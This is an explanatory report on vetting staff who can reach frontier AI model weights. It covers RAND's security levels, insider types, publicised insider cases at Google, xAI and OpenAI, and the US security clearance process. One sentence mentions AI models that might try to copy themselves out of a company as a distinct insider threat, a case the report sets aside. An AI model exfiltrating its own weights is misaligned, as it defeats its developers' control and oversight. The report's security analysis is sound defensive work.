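# Vetting staff who can reach frontier AI model weights: how far the US security clearance model fits AI companies

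## What model weights are and why staff vetting matters

Personnel vetting means checking whether to trust someone with access to valuable or dangerous things. Banks vet cashiers, airports vet baggage handlers, and governments vet officials who read secret documents. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems, must also decide whom to trust, because some of their staff can reach model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model.

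Governments already vet people through an elaborate security clearance system, and some security specialists want AI companies to borrow from it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked possible security projects with the help of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It gave fairly modest support to adapted government background checks for lab staff, which came tenth for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten for importance.

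### What a copied file gives away

A large language model works by doing a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training passes large amounts of text through this chain and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in it to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are the weights, which take up terabytes of storage for the largest models. Companies keep them mostly in data centres, though Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that some researchers still had copies on their laptops.

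*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), is the study that most later work builds on. It concentrates on weights largely for economic reasons. A rival who wants to reproduce a frontier model needs computing power, data and training know-how. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have long since exceeded both figures. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit) and chips to run it on. RAND thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy at least 15 trillion tokens of output.

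The owner loses control of the model as well as money. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief also would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, push legitimate developers towards caution. Nobody can take back a stolen copy, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

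The size of the weight files helps the defender, since moving terabytes takes time and shows up in network logs. Other secrets are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers training methods and design know-how, some of which an employee can pass on in a brief conversation. Limits on network traffic can't prevent this, so a company depends heavily on having chosen trustworthy people to protect these secrets. For weights, it can also rely on technical controls, so the value of vetting is the protection it adds to those controls.

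### Which jobs touch the weights

Most employees who use a model never need its weights file, because they send text and get text back, as customers do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, lists the work that requires direct access: training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (research into how the weights produce the model's behaviour).

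That list leaves out the people who secure and maintain the systems that hold the weights. RAND treats as sensitive any code that can access the weights and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Security engineers, system administrators and the engineers who keep the servers running all work with such code or files, even if they never train a model. RAND also warns about people with physical access, including cleaners and maintenance contractors, because anyone who can enter a room with a sensitive machine can plug a device into it.

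RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The report's compromise allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

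The example lab is an invented company with 4,000 staff in San Francisco, London and Paris, 200 of whom can reach weights. RAND's group caps would allow at most 170 people, and only if no one belonged to more than one group, so at least 30 people at the lab would have to lose their access. Withdrawing access from someone who does not need it is cheaper and more reliable than vetting them.

The restriction on output also slows theft. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to take out a one-terabyte model, and 50 people working together would need 20 months. But RAND advises companies to assume that the file is effectively at least ten times smaller, because a copy that keeps only four bits of each number still performs decently and part of a model may be useful by itself. That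 assumption cuts the time to about eight years for one person and two months for 50.

An ordinary researcher behind such an interface therefore has almost no chance of stealing the weights unnoticed. The limits do much less to stop the administrators who could loosen them or the 20 people who are allowed to make copies, although RAND would have several people approve each copy. Vetting is most useful for those jobs.

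### Four kinds of insider

An insider is a person whose authorised access lets them harm the organisation, whether by choice, under pressure or by mistake. Official definitions have moved towards this broad sense. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from CPNI, the British government's former authority on protective security, covered only people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes or intend to. *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, from its successor, NPSA, covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, which includes former employees and people who cause harm by mistake.

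The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that insiders already have credentials and know the workplace, so they can skip the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. Insiders differ a good deal, so a check that works on one may be useless on another.

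**The self-directed thief** decides to steal without anyone's prompting, for money, out of a grievance or for a cause. Such people seem to be the majority. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) draws on roughly 1,100 cases and records no outside accomplice in nearly four-fifths of them. Only 4.6% of the insiders showed signs of being disgruntled, so looking for disgruntled staff may miss most thieves. Screening applicants also can't detect an intention to steal that they haven't yet formed.

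**The recruited or coerced insider** joins honestly, and an outsider turns them later. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0% of the insiders in the Carnegie Mellon collection. That share may well be too low for AI companies, because the collection includes only cases that came to light, and intelligence services work hard to hide theirs. RAND explains that recruitment is easier than most people imagine because recruiters can hide that they work for a foreign state and invent an employer and a purpose to suit the target. For example, an employee who believes that AI is advancing too fast might hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. Coercion can begin with a request to copy one harmless-looking file, followed by a threat to report the employee for copying it.

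**The planted applicant** works for someone else from the first day. RAND calls this candidate placement and notes that a state can train agents long before it picks a target, since many employers select for similar qualities. Some plants use a false identity. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A careful identity check can expose that kind of fraud, but it will not expose an agent who applies under their own name with a genuine degree and a clean record.

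**The careless insider** means no harm. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits, citing, among other examples, the breach of the password manager LastPass. That breach began with media software on an employee's personal computer that lacked a security fix released more than two years earlier. No background check would have caught this. The remedies are training and systems that tolerate errors.

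This report covers only human staff. It excludes AI models that might try to copy themselves out of a company, which Thiergart and colleagues class as a distinct form of insider threat.

### Three forms of vetting

In employment screening, an employer checks an applicant's identity, history and criminal record once, before or at hiring. A typical check is a call to a former employer to confirm that the applicant worked there for the three years listed on their CV. Gekker and colleagues write that standard commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and cannot reveal financial vulnerability to blackmail or troubling contacts with foreign intelligence. Screening works best against a planted applicant with a false identity.

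A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. Investigators look into matters that few private employers examine, including debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and mental health treatment. An official then weighs the findings and grants or refuses access, a step called adjudication. If an engineer owes a large sum from gambling, for example, the official has to consider whether the debt would make a bribe tempting, even though it doesn't prove disloyalty. The process is thus partly an attempt to predict who could become a recruited insider, and it sometimes fails. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. AI companies cannot issue clearances themselves, and Thiergart considers the American process too slow for the industry.

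Continuous evaluation means repeatedly checking a person's records after they have received access; US agencies now call their programme continuous vetting. A typical example is an automated alert that an employee with a spotless file at hiring went bankrupt two years later. This is the only one of the three designed to detect changes in a person's circumstances, so it is the natural safeguard against recruitment and coercion. It differs from activity monitoring, in which a company logs and analyses what staff do on its own systems and might detect an unusual download.

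### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. For each class, the report defines a security level (SL) as the protection a system needs to thwart those attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks that the system should withstand | Examples of measures for staff |
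|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | Regular training and mock phishing attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Background checks on all employees; extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A reliability programme for people with direct access, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests |
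| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works with the system alone; bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |

RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 upwards, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Even SL3 covers only some insiders, and RAND's examples are disgruntled employees and industrial spies. An employee who acts for a major intelligence service has that service's money and expertise behind them, so by RAND's logic, defending against them requires SL4 or SL5. One-off employment screening is not enough even for SL3, which calls for fresh screening twice a year.

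The levels are based on expert judgement, not measured results. Nobody has shown, for example, that screening every six months stops more thefts than screening every two years. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but the higher the level, the less they agreed about remedies.

It is also hard to tell which level the companies have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but stressed that no one states this publicly. The 2026 newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to securing weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

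Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company's vetting can ever be enough to control insider theft of weights at SL5 without government help. Whether the law allows the vetting a company wants to do is already a question at much lower security levels. The example lab might want to look at the debts, foreign contacts and medical history of 200 people in three countries, but it lacks a government's powers, and no single body of employment and privacy law covers all of them.

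## What insiders at AI companies have taken and how they were caught

The public record of insider theft at AI companies consists of one conviction, a few lawsuits and pending prosecutions, some leaks, and warnings about fake job applicants. It includes no case of an employee stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose weights the owner does not release. The people in these cases took, or allegedly took, documents, code and perhaps conversations. The cases can still help test vetting methods, because court papers often give the dates on which a check might have detected a problem.

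### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019. He later took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology so he could build a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Justice Department counted more than 500 files in its original charges. The files concerned the computing systems behind Google's models, not the models' weights.

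According to the 2024 indictment, Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted text from them into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later spent about five months in China, where he helped it raise money. In 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

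Google's monitoring caught Ding once, in December 2023, when it detected that he had uploaded more files while in China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google did not discover the earlier uploads then. About three weeks later, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the main theft, about 19 months after the first upload. Security staff also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

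The alarm worked, but the follow-up was too narrow. A search of the employee's full upload history in early December would have exposed the theft before he resigned. The decisive clue came from outside Google's network, from a second job he had been doing in public.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026), but the theft convictions stand. In September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today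 reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500.

Ding's method of pasting text into a notes application works for documents but would not work for model weights, which can take up a terabyte. His case is therefore better evidence of how a company handles a suspicious employee than of how someone would steal a model.

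Prosecutors have since brought at least one similar case, in which the charges remain allegations. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers for allegedly conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to places including Iran.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

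xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li in August 2025. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the claims are breach of a confidentiality agreement, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud. What follows is the company's account, not a court's finding.

Li, one of xAI's first engineers, sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI says he took secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, and later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen them and tried to hide the theft. xAI says it found the copying in its security logs about two weeks after he left.

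Li's share sale weakens the case for copying the clearance system's checks on debt. He had just become rich, so a credit check would have made him look safer than most. A large share sale, a sudden resignation and a move to a rival were together a better warning sign, and an employer can look for that combination without searching outside records. But many honest employees also sell their shares and change jobs, so the combination justifies little more than a review of recent downloads.

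xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired at least eight xAI employees and had encouraged Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to take source code with them. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) sets out those claims. They have fared badly so far. In June 2026 the judge dismissed the suit for a second time, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her warning that xAI's theory could make employers liable whenever they ask about a candidate's past work. xAI has appealed. The dismissal concerns what OpenAI did and does not settle what Li took.

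### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. He is charged with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

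Prosecutors rely mainly on logs and camera footage for their account. From 17 August to 16 September, they say, Alfozan asked an internal AI assistant about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) adds that cameras recorded him near the room on ten days in September, although he was not authorized to use it. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to ask for help building and encrypting a recorder. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him looking behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar board in a bag that also held his wallet and ID.

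Investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the device's files, so nobody has shown that it captured a conversation. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). That statement does not cover other documents, and prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

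Alfozan's motive is in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In their own filing, they left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his business prospects or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted they found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. In late November the judge released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

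Ordinary screening would probably have found little. Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* lists earlier jobs at Meta and Nash and studies at MIT and Berkeley, based on Alfozan's LinkedIn profile. He had been a legal resident of the United States since 2020. A clearance investigator would also have asked about foreign contacts and, if Alfozan had mentioned the royal, could have asked what the royal wanted. If he had concealed the contact, a private employer would have had no power to search his personal messages. It is also unclear whether the recruitment attempts began before OpenAI hired him.

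The questions to the internal assistant were the earliest visible sign, six weeks before the device was installed. Each was harmless by itself, since new engineers often ask where rooms are. Together with his repeated visits to a room he could not book, they would have been reason enough to talk to him. *Fortune* asked OpenAI whether anyone had noticed the questions before staff found the recorder, and the company had not replied when Gioino's article appeared. The logs helped to reconstruct the events, but it is unclear whether they could have prevented them.

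Some former employees were not surprised. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story that AsiaOne published in November, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had raised concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's disorder may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use an AI agent to search it.

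OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. One source said that in August, before the recorder came to light, the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The sources were anonymous and some may hold grudges, but OpenAI did not deny that the shared repository existed. Such broad access makes vetting harder because the company has to trust more people.

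### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. The filing establishes that people have applied under false identities, but companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, and the warning does not show how many applicants Anthropic caught or whether any were hired.

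The best-documented attempts to infiltrate American employers come from North Korea, whose government places IT workers in remote jobs to earn foreign currency. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona, who had pleaded guilty, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in one such scheme. She kept company laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and reached more than 300 companies. Most of these workers want a salary, but some also steal. In June 2025 the Justice Department alleged that one scheme had given someone abroad access to export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

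KnowBe4, a security training company, has described how one of these workers got past its checks in 2024. It held four video interviews and ran a background check, which found no problems because the identity belonged to a real American. The photograph was a stock image altered with AI. KnowBe4's security team noticed the new employee only when his work laptop began to load malware.

The check failed because it confirmed that a person with that name had a clean history, but not that the applicant was that person. Comparing the applicant's face with original documents in person is a much better defence, and it costs little for jobs with access to model weights because few people hold them.

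### Weights that did leak

The weights of powerful models have leaked before, though not through the small group of insiders at a closed lab. In early 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but these included many people outside the company. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

The Mistral case comes closer to insider theft. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise a copy. Mensch did not demand its removal and joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

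The leaker worked for the customer, not for Mistral, so Mistral could not have screened them in the ordinary way. A company that gives its weights to customers or cloud providers depends on their vetting as well as its own. The compressed file also supports RAND's advice to assume that a useful copy may be much smaller than the original.

### Which measure could have caught each case

The table applies four measures to each case. The answers are judgements about what might have happened, and those for Li and Alfozan assume the allegations are true.

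| Case | Check before hiring | Later record check | Activity monitoring | Tighter access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of trade-secret theft) | Probably nothing: the theft began about three years after he joined | Possibly his Chinese company and long stay abroad | Missed a year of uploads, then caught a later one | Fewer documents to take, if his job did not require them all |
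| Li, xAI (alleged) | Probably nothing | No sign of debt; the share sale proves little | Logs showed the copying, but after he had left | Limited help if his work required the files; a block on copying to personal devices would do more |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged; denies the charge) | Probably nothing in his work history; perhaps a foreign contact, if he disclosed it | Perhaps the recruitment attempts, if he reported them | Odd questions about rooms and executives six weeks before | A door that kept him out of a room he had no right to enter |
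| Applicants with false identities | The best chance, if someone matches the person to the documents | Little: the real owner's record stays clean | Malware or remote-control software on the work laptop | Limits what a new employee can reach |
| Mistral leak (admitted by the company) | Only the customer could have made one | Only the customer could have made one | A watermark, useful after the leak | The surest remedy: keep the file and sell access to the model |

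A check before hiring has a clear advantage in only one row of the table, false identities. The three employees had ordinary careers in the industry, and at least in Ding's case the wrongdoing began years after he joined. A later record check does somewhat better, but it depends on information that a private employer may struggle to get, such as a directorship in China or a conversation with a foreign royal. Monitoring picked up something in nearly every case, but usually too late to prevent the loss. Late detection is of little use for weights, because nobody can take them back.

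Tighter limits on access look like the strongest protection overall. Researchers drew the same lesson from the OpenAI case, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). But these limits cannot protect a company from the few people who must be able to copy the weights.

These few cases can't show how well each measure works, because they include only people who got through whatever screening their employer used. A spy turned away by a background check wouldn't appear in a court record, so screening's successes leave hardly any public trace, while monitoring's successes leave plenty because its logs become evidence. Prosecutors and journalists may also pay more attention to thefts with a foreign connection, so the sample can't show whether foreign staff pose a greater risk.

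The absence of a known weight theft is also weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. If only one weight theft in five became public, and three had taken place, the chance that all three were still secret would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

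## How the US government clears people for access to secrets

The US government can find out far more about a person than a private employer can, because anyone who wants access to its secrets must answer questions about foreign ties, and investigators then check the answers. More than 100 federal agencies take part, but the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office. DCSA also makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

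An invented applicant, Nadia, illustrates the clearance process. She is a software engineer and US citizen whom a defence contractor wants to hire for a Top Secret project.

### Sponsorship and the grading of the post

Nadia cannot apply for a clearance herself. Her employer has to request it, and the employer needs the government's approval first. A company cannot apply for that approval itself either; a federal agency with classified work to contract out, or a company that already has approval, must sponsor it, according to the federal regulation reprinted on CustomsMobile. None of a company's staff may see classified information until the government has found the company eligible, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

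The company then has to show that Nadia's work on a classified contract requires access. The eCFR rules require contractors to request as few clearances as possible and forbid them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. A company may begin the process before a new employee arrives only if she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of receiving her clearance. An AI company with no classified contract therefore can't put its researchers forward for clearance.

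The depth of the investigation depends on how much damage the holder of the post could do to national security. Officials grade a post "noncritical sensitive" if the holder could do serious damage, "critical sensitive" if the damage could be exceptionally grave, and "special sensitive" if it could be too great to estimate. They grade classified information on a similar scale. Its disclosure could cause damage if it is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. Nadia's post is critical sensitive because she would work with Top Secret files.

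A post can also be sensitive even if its holder never sees a classified document. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, a post's sensitivity depends only on whether its holder could materially harm national security. An administrator who could shut down a military network would qualify. AI companies could apply the same idea without government help by grading the administrators and researchers who work around their weights according to the harm each could do.

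### The questionnaire and the investigation

Nadia fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Many of the questions cover the past seven or ten years. She also gives her fingerprints and shows an original or certified document that proves her citizenship.

The contractor's security officer reads the applicant's form to check that it is complete, but may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. The company later learns whether the applicant is eligible. An AI company that relied on clearances would likewise learn whether each employee was eligible, but few of the facts behind the decision.

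Agencies have used the same three questionnaires for more than 30 years. According to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, DCSA began to introduce a simpler replacement in April 2026 and had collected just over 300 completed copies by the end of June. Investigators sent back 2.9% of cases that quarter for paperwork faults such as missing fingerprints, which took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

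Investigators next compare the form with police, credit, employment and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. Interviews account for much of the cost. In DCSA's (2025) price list for other agencies, an FBI fingerprint check costs $10, a credit check $12 and a search of the FBI's investigation files $24. An interview with one acquaintance costs $424, and a full interview with the applicant costs $1,139.

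Some agencies add a polygraph test, whose accuracy is a separate question. Officials may not refuse a clearance because of the machine's readings alone.

### From five tiers to three

For years the government has sorted its background investigations into five tiers. Tier 3 is for Secret clearances and Tier 5 is for Top Secret ones. The others cover ordinary posts and "public trust" posts, whose holders could damage confidence in the government without threatening national security. A reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, merges the five tiers into three.

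| New tier | Old tiers | Posts and clearances | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Low-risk posts and building passes; no clearance | $197 | $197 |
| Moderate | 2 and 3 | Moderate-risk public trust posts; Confidential and Secret clearances | $455 | $845 |
| High | 4 and 5 | High-risk public trust posts; Top Secret clearances and access to intelligence compartments | $4,460 (Tier 4) or $5,890 (Tier 5) | $6,000 |

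The prices are for the year from October 2026 and exclude the cost of deciding the case. DCSA announced them in August 2025, subject to final approval. The new moderate-tier price includes extras that DCSA otherwise bills separately, so the rise is less steep than it looks. Under the old system, a Secret investigation that turns up something worrying can lead to an interview, which adds $1,056, and enquiries abroad add $990.

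In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to offer investigations under the new standards, and the rest have until the end of September 2027. Nadia would therefore probably still go through Tier 5. The reform also replaces reinvestigation every few years with continuous vetting after someone is cleared.

### The 13 guidelines and the whole person

After the investigation, an adjudicator evaluates the findings. Since June 2017, SEAD 4 has set the same 13 guidelines for adjudicators at all federal agencies. The Department of Energy applies them to decisions about access to nuclear material as well as classified documents.

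| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage or sabotage |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom someone could apply pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | A post in a foreign government |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | A lie on the questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth without a known source |
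| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving |
| H. Drugs and substance misuse | Illegal drug use |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement (counselling alone does not count against anyone) |
| J. Criminal conduct | A serious offence, or a pattern of minor ones |
| K. Handling protected information | Taking restricted files home |
| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation |
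| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system |

Linwei Ding's undeclared company in China would have raised concerns under at least Guidelines B (foreign influence) and L (outside activities). Xuechen Li's $7 million would probably not have raised concerns under Guideline F (financial considerations), because it came from a lawful share sale.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that mitigate it. The adjudicator weighs them all together, including anything in the applicant's favor, without using points or a pass mark. Officials call this the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers nine things about any troubling conduct: how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, their motive, whether someone could use it to pressure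 them, and whether it is likely to recur.

An adjudicator can refuse a clearance because of one serious problem or several small ones that form a pattern. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant, whereas in a criminal court it counts in the defendant's favour. The standards differ because a court decides whether to punish someone for a past act, while an adjudicator decides whether to take a risk on someone's future behaviour.

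### An example with foreign relatives and debt

Nadia became a US citizen 12 years ago. Her parents, both retired teachers, live in a country known to target Americans for their secrets, and her brother works there for a state-owned telephone company. She speaks to all three every week. She also ran up $38,000 in credit card debt after a divorce and seven months without work, and missed several payments.

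Her relatives are a concern under guideline B because that country's government could threaten or reward them to influence her, even though neither she nor they have done anything wrong. Her brother's job makes this easier. The guideline excuses casual and infrequent contact, but weekly calls are neither. It also counts deep and long-standing ties to the United States in a person's favor, and Nadia has two children at school, a house and her whole career there. Her parents have no official position, and she has reported every foreign trip.

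Her debt falls under guideline F. The guideline makes allowance for causes largely beyond a person's control, such as divorce or job loss, provided the person acted responsibly. Nadia went to a non-profit debt counsellor and agreed a repayment plan with her creditors. She has since made 17 monthly payments of $1,000 and still owes $21,000.

The adjudicator must also consider the two problems together. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the debt could offer her money through her brother. Before the repayments began, that combination might well have led to a refusal. Now the debt is shrinking and the government knows about the brother, so the case for approval looks stronger. The adjudicator could grant the clearance with a warning that she may lose the job if she misses more payments. If the concern were more serious but still manageable, the adjudicator could recommend a formal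 exception.

Another adjudicator could refuse her on the same facts, because doubt counts against her and there is no formula for how much doubt is too much. This inconsistency is a weakness of the method, and a company that copied the method would have the same weakness.

If Nadia had left her brother off the form, the omission would probably have hurt her chances more than her relationship to him. Under the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to an unfavourable decision, although an applicant can reduce the harm somewhat by promptly correcting an omission before anyone confronts her. Dishonesty counts as a security risk in itself because the system depends heavily on what people report about their own lives.

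If the decision is favourable, Nadia signs a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. Even then, she may see only the classified information she needs for her work. If she moves to another agency, it must normally accept her clearance.

### Waiting times, backlog and price

Contractors' staff wait longest. DCSA's 2026 averages for them were 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a first Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site.

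| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If Nadia's case started on 1 January, she could expect a decision at the end of August. More than half of that time would pass after the investigators had finished, so hiring more of them would address only part of the delay.

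The figures for the whole government are better. In January to March 2026, the average case took 148 days from start to finish at the high-risk level, which includes Top Secret, and 85 days at the moderate-risk level, which includes Secret. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The targets are 75 and 40 days. The high-risk figure was down from 220 days in the summer of 2025. In April to June 2026, investigations alone averaged 82 days at the high level and 57 at the moderate level, counting all cases.

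Older statistics are less reliable. GAO examined about 300 figures from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found more than 60% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Much of the data the government gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated waiting times. The agencies say they have since corrected their method. GAO also found that average times for first Top Secret clearances increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, so waits were already long when the recent improvement began.

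DCSA's backlog fell from 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by June. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a higher figure for the same quarter, more than 152,000, and attributes the growth to new requests and to alerts about people who already hold clearances. The delays affect agencies that badly need technical staff. In September 2026, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

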